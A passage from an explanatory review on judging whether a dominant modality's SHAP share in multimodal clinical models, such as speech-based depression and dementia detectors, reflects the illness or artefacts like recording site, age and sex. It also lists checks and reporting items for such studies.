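The ComParE scores of 0.67 from silence and 0.66 from the full recording are no better than the constant answer's score, so they are weak evidence of any signal, whether from speech or from the room. The wav2vec score of 0.74 is more suggestive, but the test set has only about 55 people, and a few of them could account for the difference. The constant answer's exact score also depends on how many of those 55 are depressed.

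Jouaiti and Ma also tried using only the first second of each recording. On E-DAIC, this scored the same as using the full recording with all three feature sets, although 84% of the first seconds contain no speech. This could mean that the model used a cue present throughout the recording, or that it learned very little.

Results on the other corpora were mixed. In UCLASS, every speaker stutters, so the task was to identify where the recording was made. Models using only silence did this well, which confirms that these features contain information about the recording site. In MDVR-KCL, models performed better on full recordings than on silence with every feature set, as expected if speech is the main source of information.

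The Neurovoz result is the most puzzling. The corpus has nearly equal numbers of patients and controls, so a constant answer would score only about 0.35, yet silence scored between 0.65 and 0.71. Its creators report using the same equipment and environment for everyone. The recordings may still differ in some unnoticed way, or the "silence" may include breathing and faint speech sounds that the software did not detect as speech.

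### Loudness in TORGO

TORGO contains recordings of 15 speakers with and without dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech). In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) found that most dysarthria classifiers they tested did as well or better on TORGO's non-speech segments than on its speech segments. They also found that recording conditions differed between speakers with and without dysarthria.

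Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for a TORGO model with eGeMAPS features and found that the most important features were related to loudness. Dysarthria can make people speak too loudly or too softly, but loudness also depends on the microphone's position and settings. A reader can't tell from the Shapley values which explanation is right.

They then rescaled every recording to the same average energy and trained the model again:

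| Audio | F1 before volume normalisation | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First second | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Silence | 0.90 | 0.92 |

For full recordings, the attribution shifted to variation in the first formant (a resonance of the vocal tract) and in one measure of the sound's spectrum. These features also seem clinically plausible, since dysarthria affects articulation. An analyst who saw only the new attributions might conclude that normalisation had fixed the problem.

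The silence score shows that removing the cue SHAP ranked highest left plenty of other information about the label in the non-speech parts of the recordings. This is the overlap problem from the previous section, where several features carry the same information.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because 20% of 15 speakers is only three people. But Schu and colleagues also found TORGO's recording problem with several other classifiers, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this one test.

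### When silence is a symptom

A good objection to the silence studies is that silence can be part of an illness. Clinicians often describe depressed speech as slow and delayed, and people with dementia may pause to find words. Timing also mattered in the depression models of Hu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues. If a model detects depression from pauses, audio's share of the attribution may reflect a real symptom.

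The objection depends on whether the model uses how long the silences last or what they sound like. Two altered versions of each recording would separate these:

- **Timing without the room:** replace every pause with pure digital silence of the same length.
- **The room without timing:** join the pauses together and cut the result to a fixed length.

If the model still performs well on only the first version, pauses are the better explanation, and if it does so on only the second, the room is the better explanation. The speech in the first version should also be removed or replaced with a constant tone, so that the model can't rely on the voice or the background noise.

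Liu and colleagues came close to the second version. They joined the silences together and gave the model the first 35 seconds, but not the pause lengths. The joins might still have revealed something about those lengths, but processing the sound cut accuracy from 98.9% to 63.1% even though it left the joins in place. Pauses therefore can't explain most of the Pitt result. The E-DAIC and Neurovoz studies are less conclusive on this question.

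Even a genuine pause may reflect something other than the illness the model is supposed to detect. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) studied older people who had been assessed for both conditions. Timing features were still associated with depression after adjustment for age and gender. After further adjustment for scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.066. Formant features remained significant.

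Some of the apparent link between timing and depression may therefore come from cognitive decline. But the change in p-value doesn't prove that timing is unrelated to depression. Depression can itself impair concentration and lower a cognitive score, so adjusting for that score could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### Age and sex as risk factors, artefacts and sounds

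Age can affect SHAP attributions in at least three ways. Dementia is more common in older people, so age is a legitimate risk factor. A study may also have recruited patients who are older than its controls, which exaggerates the link between age and dementia. Finally, a model with no age column may still use vocal cues to age, in which case SHAP attributes their effect to audio.

Suppose a dementia study has 100 patients and 100 controls. Eighty patients but only 20 controls are over 70, and the voice reveals only whether a person is over 70. A model that labels everyone over 70 as a patient and everyone else as a control is right about 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. If audio is its only input, audio receives all the SHAP attribution. But the model gives everyone over 70 the same answer, so the voice adds no information beyond what their date of birth would provide.

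Adding an age column doesn't necessarily correct the voice input's SHAP share, because the model can get information about age from either the column or the voice. Comparing patients and controls of the same age reveals the problem and separates a sampling artefact from a useful voice cue. It can't show how much age matters as a risk factor, though, because age no longer differs between the groups.

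In *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) classified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrical recordings of the heart and other clinical data. Age was among the ten features with the largest Shapley values for the paroxysmal type, in which episodes come and go. After they applied a method for removing bias, age dropped out of the top ten.

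They interpret this as less reliance on a "spurious" demographic correlation. But age could be a legitimate clue to the type of atrial fibrillation, because the risk of the condition rises with age and it often becomes more persistent over time. Their method trains one part of the network to capture bias by giving extra weight to cases that the model already predicts confidently. This assumes that shortcuts are easy to learn, but real risk factors can be easy to learn too.

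The debiased model had a higher AUC, 0.856 compared with 0.825. This is consistent with removing a harmful shortcut, but the method changed much more than the use of age, and the dataset was small. A test at a hospital with a different mix of ages would be more informative. The change in ranking shows that the model's use of age changed relative to other features, but not whether the original use was wrong.

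Zhu and colleagues also point out that missing data can reflect how a study was run. In a major Alzheimer's dataset, brain scans are often missing for people with advanced dementia because of enrolment rules. A model could then learn that a missing scan means severe illness, a rule that would fail at a hospital that scans everyone.

### Speech studies that take age and sex into account

Sex is especially easy to hear in a voice. In the study of older people's speech, a model based on formants wrongly flagged 48 people as depressed. Of these, 43 (90%) were women, although women made up only 67% of the sample. Among people without depression, the model misclassified 38% of the women but only 9% of the men. The researchers suggest that it confused ordinary differences between men's and women's voices with signs of depression.

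The risk also applies to transcripts. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of language models associated with the speaker's gender, and dementia detection became slightly worse. Detection could have worsened because the change removed a shortcut, removed information about a real difference in risk, or damaged something useful that shared the same weights.

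In E-DAIC, age is unlikely to be much of a shortcut. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) reports an average age of 41.6 for depressed participants and 41.1 for the others. Sex differs more: 31 of the 66 depressed participants are women, compared with 74 of the other 209. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but a model can still learn it.

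A model that only recognised women would have an AUC of about 0.56 on these participants. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's audio model got 0.569 on the 86 new E-DAIC sessions. The figures come from different groups of people and use slightly different labels, so they don't show that the audio model relied on speakers' sex. But a model could reach an AUC that low without detecting any signs of depression. Reporting results separately for men and women would help show whether this one did.

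Matching is a stronger precaution, but it has limits. In ANDROIDS, patients could still be identified from the interviewer's prompts even though the groups were matched on age, gender and education.

### Video has weaker evidence of artefacts

No published study appears to have documented a recording or site artefact in clinical video as clearly as the silence studies did for audio, but such artefacts are plausible. For example, if a clinic placed its camera lower than a university did, measured head angles could reveal where each person was filmed.

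Most of the available evidence concerns models that do worse on new data. *On the Validity of Head Motion Patterns as Generalisable Depression Biomarkers* (2025) found that models based on head movement did best when trained and tested on the same dataset, and points to differences between datasets in recording context and in the definition of depression. *Faces of the Mind* (2024) attributes very high accuracies in facial studies to overfitting to narrow populations and recording conditions, but doesn't test this. Poor transfer could come from a shortcut, but people may also move differently in an interview than in a reading task.

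Sadeghi and colleagues provide some evidence that a strong facial signal can reflect more than how the data were collected. They trained facial models on German participants who viewed videos and words on a smartphone, then tested them on the English-language interviews in E-DAIC, where the best AUC was 0.70. A cue specific to the German laboratory should not have worked on E-DAIC. The German patients and controls were also similar in age and sex, so those differences would have been of little use for telling the groups apart during training.

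The 0.70 was the highest of several results on a test set of only 56 people, so it probably overstates how well the models transfer. When trained on all the German participants with the same diagnostic labels, the seven versions scored between 0.55 and 0.70. Models trained and tested within E-DAIC reached only 0.58, so there is little predictive performance in that corpus for a recording artefact to explain.

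## How to check what a dominant input means

When one input type has a large share of the attribution, it helps to check whether the explanation describes the model correctly, and then whether what the model relies on reflects the illness. The explanation comes first because there's no point asking what can be learned about depression from the voice if the model barely uses it. This first check takes only recalculation and refitting, while the second also takes knowledge of how researchers collected the data, and often new recordings.

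A plausible explanation doesn't answer either question. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) asked six neurosurgeons how well heatmaps of brain scans matched their clinical judgement. The surgeons hardly agreed with one another (an agreement score of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers also scored each heatmap by how well it highlighted the tumour in the scans that mattered. The scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped too much for a doctor to use them to spot errors.

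### Recalculate the share

The easiest check is to recalculate the share with a second reference, and with each modality as a single player. If audio has the largest share every time, its lead doesn't depend on those choices.

If the results differ, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both analyses explain the same output (a probability and its log-odds can give different shares) and divide the inputs into the same features. They then suggest comparing the value functions and references, and rerunning any sampled estimates with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but many such methods calculate different quantities, so their results need not agree.

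Agreement can mislead too. Two methods that both replace absent inputs with zeros will share any bias that the zeros cause.

### Refit the model

An input's SHAP share in one fitted model may depend on the random seed or on which patients were in the training set. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports an example from the Framingham heart data. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors by SHAP in one model of an ensemble, but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

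The stability of feature rankings varies with the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five highest-ranked features across pairs of refits. Two fits of a tree ensemble usually had four or five in common, and two fits of a neural network had two or three. Different types of model agreed on only about three, so an input type's share of attribution in an XGBoost model may not apply to a neural network trained on the same patients.

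Modality totals can be steadier than the ranks of single columns. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), rankings of all features correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 between folds, but rankings within a small group of related features correlated at only 0.57 to 0.66. The related features changed order while the group kept roughly the same position. If attribution shifts between columns from different modalities, though, the modality totals will change too.

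The measured stability of a feature ranking also depends on what varies between refits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained models with 50 seeds and found that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when the test set changed with the seed, compared with 23% when the training and test sets were fixed. A fixed test set isolates variation in the model. To include uncertainty about who took part, researchers should also resample the training participants, keeping each person's data on one side of the split.

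If the dominant input's share of the total attribution stays between 55% and 65% over 50 refits, its dominance didn't come from one random seed, but the model may still rely on a shortcut that it learns in every refit.

### Conformal Shapley intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* puts a range around each modality's contribution. Its method uses conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval from held-out cases so that it covers a chosen proportion of new ones:

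1. Split the data in half. On the first half, train a separate model for every combination of modalities. Three modalities need seven models, plus a baseline that uses no inputs.
2. For each person in the second half, measure how much each combination reduces the prediction error relative to the baseline. Calculate each modality's Shapley value from these reductions.
3. Estimate how the high and low ends of these values vary with people's characteristics, and use the estimates to give a range for a new person.

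These intervals describe a modality's predictive value across several models, not its SHAP share in one model. Because the method trains each model once, they show how much the modality's contribution varies between people. Measuring how much it would change with a new training set still requires refitting the models.

The paper applied the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a cognitive score from measures of amyloid, tau (another protein linked to the disease) and cortical thickness on MRI. Most of the improvement came from the first two modalities selected. The paper also tested whether each modality mattered in 12 subgroups. The p-value for MRI was 0.0002 in women and 1.00 in men, which the paper relates to sex differences in how the disease progresses.

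These p-values need to be interpreted with caution. The test is one-sided, so a value near 1 means MRI's estimated contribution was negative, not just small. The standard error is calculated from the spread of about 175 fitted values and leaves out the error in the fitted curve that produced them. Because of this omission and the 36 tests, some very small p-values could appear even if there is no real difference between groups.

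### Randomise the model or the labels

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one of two randomisation tests. In one, the researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. In the other, they shuffle the labels among the training patients and retrain the model. The attributions should change in both cases. If they don't, they can't be describing what the model learned.

Guided backpropagation, a method for producing heatmaps, fails both tests. The survey reports no results for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, so researchers who use them should run the tests themselves.

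Shuffled labels also give a baseline for a modality's share, because percentages add up to 100 even when there is nothing to learn. In the design with 384 text columns and 148 columns each for audio and video, if a model trained on shuffled labels spread its attribution evenly over the columns, text would get 56% by absolute sum and the other two 22% each. A text share of 56% with the real labels would then be unremarkable. In practice, some columns are easier to overfit than others, so running the shuffle many times gives a better baseline than column counts.

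If an input type's share of the attribution stays the same when the model is retrained on shuffled labels, that share is no evidence of a link between the input and the label. SHAP may still be right, since the retrained model may really use the inputs in the same proportions. A change in the share proves little, because the share would also change for a model that learned a shortcut.

### Mask or remove the credited inputs

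Another way to test an explanation is to mask inputs in order of the importance it assigns them and watch the output. If the ranking is right, masking the highest-ranked inputs first should change the output sooner than masking the lowest-ranked first.

Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, did this for models that predict a month ahead whether a cancer will spread. They used records from a Swedish hospital for 743 patients with breast cancer, 387 with colon cancer, 870 with lung cancer and 1,890 with prostate cancer. The inputs were demographics and past diagnoses, laboratory results, medication and clinical notes.

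Masking the top-ranked features first changed the output faster for colon, lung and prostate cancer. For breast cancer, the order made almost no difference. Rugolon and colleagues conclude that all four explanations are at least moderately faithful, and suggest that the breast cancer model spreads its reliance over many features. That may be true, but a ranking unrelated to the model would produce the same result, so the test gives little support to the breast cancer model's SHAP explanation.

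Masking also creates unrealistic records. The remove-and-retrain test avoids this by removing, say, the top-ranked 10% of columns from the training and test data and training a new model. The researcher then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random 10%. According to *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026), a benchmark of this kind found that many common attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

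When inputs share information, a correct explanation can fail this test because the new model can get the same information from another input. A shortcut such as the air conditioner's hum would pass the test easily.

### Try models with a known answer

Explanation methods are easier to judge when the right answer is known in advance. Hasić and colleagues built two classifiers that receive a picture of a digit and a written record containing a number. One learned to name the digit in the picture and the other to name the number in the record. These are the average shares that three methods gave to the correct modality:

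| Method | Image share when the picture decides | Text share when the record decides |
|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| KernelSHAP, summed by modality | 63.1% | 48.4% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 64.6% |

MM-SHAP assigned most of the attribution to text even when the task depended only on the image. InterSHAP, which treats each modality as a single player, ranked the correct modality first for every input. This is consistent with the earlier argument against comparing absolute sums between modalities, although the two methods may also differ in how they remove inputs.

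An older test by Jin and colleagues had mixed results. They examined 16 heatmap methods on a network that grades brain tumours from four kinds of MRI scan. As the standard for comparison, they calculated a Shapley value for each kind of scan, using the network's accuracy as the value function and replacing absent scans with zeros. They then checked whether each method's heatmaps ranked the kinds of scan in the same order as the Shapley values.

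For the 13 methods that could be tested this way, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Gradient SHAP scored 0.53, so it put about 4.6 of the six possible pairs of scans in the right order. Most methods identified the important scans reasonably well on average, but results varied a lot between patients. Since the standard measured accuracy, a heatmap could disagree with it and still correctly show what the network used.

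The methods did worse at finding the right region within a scan. On artificial tumours, where the right region was known, the best score was 0.49 out of 1. Guided backpropagation got that score even though it is the method that fails both randomisation tests, so relying on a single check is risky.

### Train with and without the modality

Once the share holds up, the question is what the modality contributes. The single-modality and retraining comparisons described earlier help to answer this, and the Swedish study shows why they should accompany SHAP shares. The table gives AUCs on the held-out patients:

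| Cancer | Largest SHAP share | That modality alone | Notes alone | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Demographics and diagnoses | 0.677 | 0.804 | 0.837 |
| Colon | Notes | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.820 |
| Lung | Notes | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.819 |
| Prostate | Medication | 0.614 | 0.791 | 0.861 |

The notes were the best single input for all four cancers but had the largest share for only two. For prostate cancer, medication had the largest share but the lowest AUC of any single input. Medication may still be useful in combination with the other inputs. Retraining without it would test this, but the study doesn't report that comparison. MinShap's minimum contributions can also help identify redundant inputs when the method's assumptions hold.

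### Strip out the supposed signal

Stripping tests remove part of an input and check how well the model performs on the rest. The silence-only and prompts-only tests keep only the parts that shouldn't reveal the illness, so good performance is a warning that the model may be relying on a giveaway. Other tests remove a suspected giveaway and check whether the model still performs well.

Rugolon and colleagues worried that the notes might already mention the spread of the cancer. They deleted every sentence containing "metastas" or a tumour-stage code and tested the models again. The AUC fell from 0.820 to 0.729 for colon cancer and from 0.861 to 0.848 for prostate cancer. The breast and lung results didn't change.

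The researchers suggest that the results may not have changed because the test patients' notes contained no such sentences. In that case, the test couldn't have detected a problem. The colon result is also uncertain because its test set had only about 77 patients. When the researchers repeated the analysis over five test folds, the colon AUC fell only from 0.752 to 0.735.

Papers should therefore report how many inputs a stripping test changed and discuss what the test missed, such as a note that describes the spread of the cancer in different words.

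### Switch off an input in the finished model

Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, provide a framework for studying how a trained model behaves when an input is missing, as can happen in a clinic. They replace the missing input with zeros and don't retrain the model, because retraining would show how well a different model could perform.

Their main example predicts ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates a type of heart failure. To test the framework, they made artificial data in which an ultrasound scan (echo) carried most of the information and an electrical recording (ECG) and laboratory tests carried less. These are the average errors for 225 test cases, in percentage points:

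| Inputs left on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Echo | 9.7 |
| ECG | 12.9 |
| Laboratory tests | 13.4 |
| Echo and either other input | about 8.3 |
| ECG and laboratory tests | 11.3 |
| All three | about 7.5 |

Removing echo added 3.8 points to the error, compared with 0.9 for ECG and 0.7 for laboratory tests. Removing echo increased the error most in 125 of the 225 cases, ECG in 56, and laboratory tests in 44, so the dominant input overall is not the most important one for every patient. The researchers created this pattern deliberately, so the table shows that the framework works as intended, but not that echo matters more in real patients.

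The framework also separates loud failures from silent ones. If a patient's true value is 35%, a prediction of 42% is a loud failure because it is wrong but close enough to the threshold that a doctor might look again. A prediction of 55% is a silent failure because it is too far from the threshold to prompt a second look. In a two-input version of the artificial data, echo was the more valuable input, but the proportion of failures that were silent was about the same without echo (31%) as without ECG (32%).

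On 245 real cases from one US hospital, zeroing echo raised the average error from 10.28 to 18.57 points and lowered the AUC from 0.766 to 0.693. Zeroing ECG raised the error to 15.13 but lowered the AUC only to 0.750. The ECG zeros may have shifted most predictions in the same direction, which would increase the error without changing the ranking much. A model retrained without ECG might do considerably better, so the 15.13 doesn't measure how much information ECG adds.

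### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Some shortcuts affect only a few patients, and an average share can hide them. Hasić and colleagues designed Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) to find unusual cases in classifiers that use images and text. It works as follows:

1. Take one prediction and generate small edits to the image and text that change it. Keep edits whose effect survives small random changes to the image.
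2. Run the classifier on four pairs: both originals, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edits.
3. Calculate the separate effects of the image and the text, and their interaction.
4. Compare these three signed values with those for a reference group of cases, and flag the case if few others are similar.
5. Look at the edits to see what the classifier was responding to.

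Suppose the log-odds of the original prediction are 3.0 with both the original image and text, 2.0 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text, and −2.0 with neither. The image effect is 2.0 − (−2.0) = 4.0, and the text effect is −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5. The interaction is 3.0 − 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The image effect is 80% of the total change of 5.0. If text dominates in most of the reference cases, this case is unusual.

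Hasić and colleagues tested the method by planting shortcuts. In 2% of digit pictures, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0. In another test, a line of text revealed the answer in 2% of records. In a set of chest X-rays with reports, 6% had a hospital marker that indicated an abnormal result. They looked at cases where the classifier followed the shortcut despite the other evidence. On the X-rays, the marker raised the image's average share from 18.8% to 77.7%.

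These are the AUCs for separating shortcut cases from ordinary ones:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |

At one review threshold, CMA flagged all the image shortcuts, 73.8% of the text shortcuts, and no ordinary cases. The test was small, with at most 15 cases per group for digits and 10 for X-rays. InterSHAP detected the shortcuts about as well, so CMA's main advantage is that its edits also locate them. The areas it edited overlapped closely with the planted markers (0.97 out of 1 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays).

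The main limitation is that CMA finds cases that are unusual for the model. If nearly every patient's recording contains the hum of the clinic and nearly every control's doesn't, relying on background noise is normal for the model, so no case stands out. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected. The planted shortcuts were rare, so the near-perfect AUCs don't apply to recording artefacts like those in the Pitt corpus. CMA could also flag a legitimate but rare symptom.

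### Compare like with like, then change the site

Shortcuts that are present throughout a dataset need a different comparison. Researchers can calculate the AUC among people of the same sex and similar age who were recorded in the same room, or train on a matched sample. Matching leaves fewer people, and it can miss unrecorded differences or remove part of the real signal.

Testing a model on data from another site covers more differences at once. As with the head-movement models, a fall in performance doesn't prove the model used a shortcut. Good performance doesn't rule one out either, because both sites may have recorded patients in a clinic and controls elsewhere. The strongest test uses a site that recorded everyone in the same room, with the same equipment and interviewer. No one has tested the Swedish cancer models on data from another site.

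### An invented example

Suppose researchers train a depression model on audio and text from 200 depressed people and 200 controls. All the numbers in this example are invented. Audio gets 69% of the SHAP attribution, and the researchers want to know whether depression is audible.

With a second SHAP reference, audio receives 66% of the attribution. Over 50 refits, its share ranges from 61% to 74%. With shuffled labels, it averages 46%. The explanation appears sound, and the model does rely mostly on audio.

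The AUC is 0.86 with both inputs, 0.82 with audio alone and 0.70 with text alone. Audio therefore predicts the label by itself, and adding it to text improves prediction a lot. Many papers would conclude from this that the voice carries information about depression.

**Where people were recorded.** The clinic recorded 160 of the depressed people and 40 of the controls. A university recorded the other 40 depressed people and 160 controls. If you pick one depressed person and one control at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the depressed person was at the clinic and the control at the university. There is a 32% chance that both were at the same site. A model that only recognises the site gets the first kind of pair right and half of the second, so its AUC is

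$$0.64 + \frac{0.32}{2} = 0.80$$

This is nearly as high as the audio model's 0.82.

A model given recordings stripped down to fixed-length clips of background noise gets an AUC of 0.80, while one given only the timing of speech and pauses gets 0.53.

**Same-site comparisons.** The researchers retrain on 40 depressed people and 40 controls from each site and compare people only with others from the same site. Audio alone now scores 0.55, text alone 0.70, and both together 0.71. Audio's SHAP share falls to 21%.

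**A new hospital.** Everyone there was recorded in the same room. The original audio model gets 0.54 and the text model 0.68.

The original explanation was right about the model, and audio did improve predictions in the original dataset, but most of the improvement came from recognising where people were recorded. The results don't rule out an effect of depression on the voice, because with 160 people, the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.46 to 0.64. A better study would record both groups in the same room and recruit more people.

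### What different results support

Each row assumes that the tests used people the model had not seen and had enough of them to detect a useful difference.

| Pattern of results | Supported reading |
|---|---|
| The leading modality changes with the reference or the refit | The analysis doesn't establish which modality the model uses most |
| Large, stable share; near chance alone; no loss when retrained without it | The model uses the modality but gains nothing from it |
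| Large, stable share; near chance alone; clear loss when retrained without it | The modality helps through other inputs, as a suppressor or through joint information |
| Predicts well alone; little loss when retrained without it | The other inputs can largely replace it |
| Predicts well alone and adds accuracy, but not within sites or matched groups | Its value comes mainly from the site or from the characteristics used for matching |
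| Predicts well alone and adds accuracy, including within matched groups and at a site with uniform recording | The modality probably carries information about the illness that the other inputs lack |
| Small share; predicts well alone | The modality is informative, but this model makes little use of it |

### What a paper should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Applied to a modality's share, it asks for:

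1. The model, its training data and the output explained, such as a probability or log-odds.
2. What counts as a feature, how the features form modalities, and the rule for adding up attributions.
3. The reference, including which patients it came from.
4. The value function, such as marginal or conditional.
5. How the method chose coalitions, and how many.
6. Which mathematical properties the method guarantees, such as attributions that add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
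7. Sampling error, random seeds and the uncertainty of the results.
8. The result of a model-randomisation or label-randomisation test.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness, such as remove-and-retrain, and at least one of stability.
10. Known problems that could affect the analysis, such as correlated inputs.

This covers the explanation. A paper that also makes a claim about the illness should add:

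- The accuracy of the explained model on new people, with an interval and the score of a constant answer.
- Results for each modality alone and for the model retrained without it.
- How many people lacked each modality, and what replaced the missing data.
- Where, when and with what equipment the researchers recorded each group, and whether the inputs include an interviewer's speech.
- Results within sites, age groups and sexes, and at an independent site.
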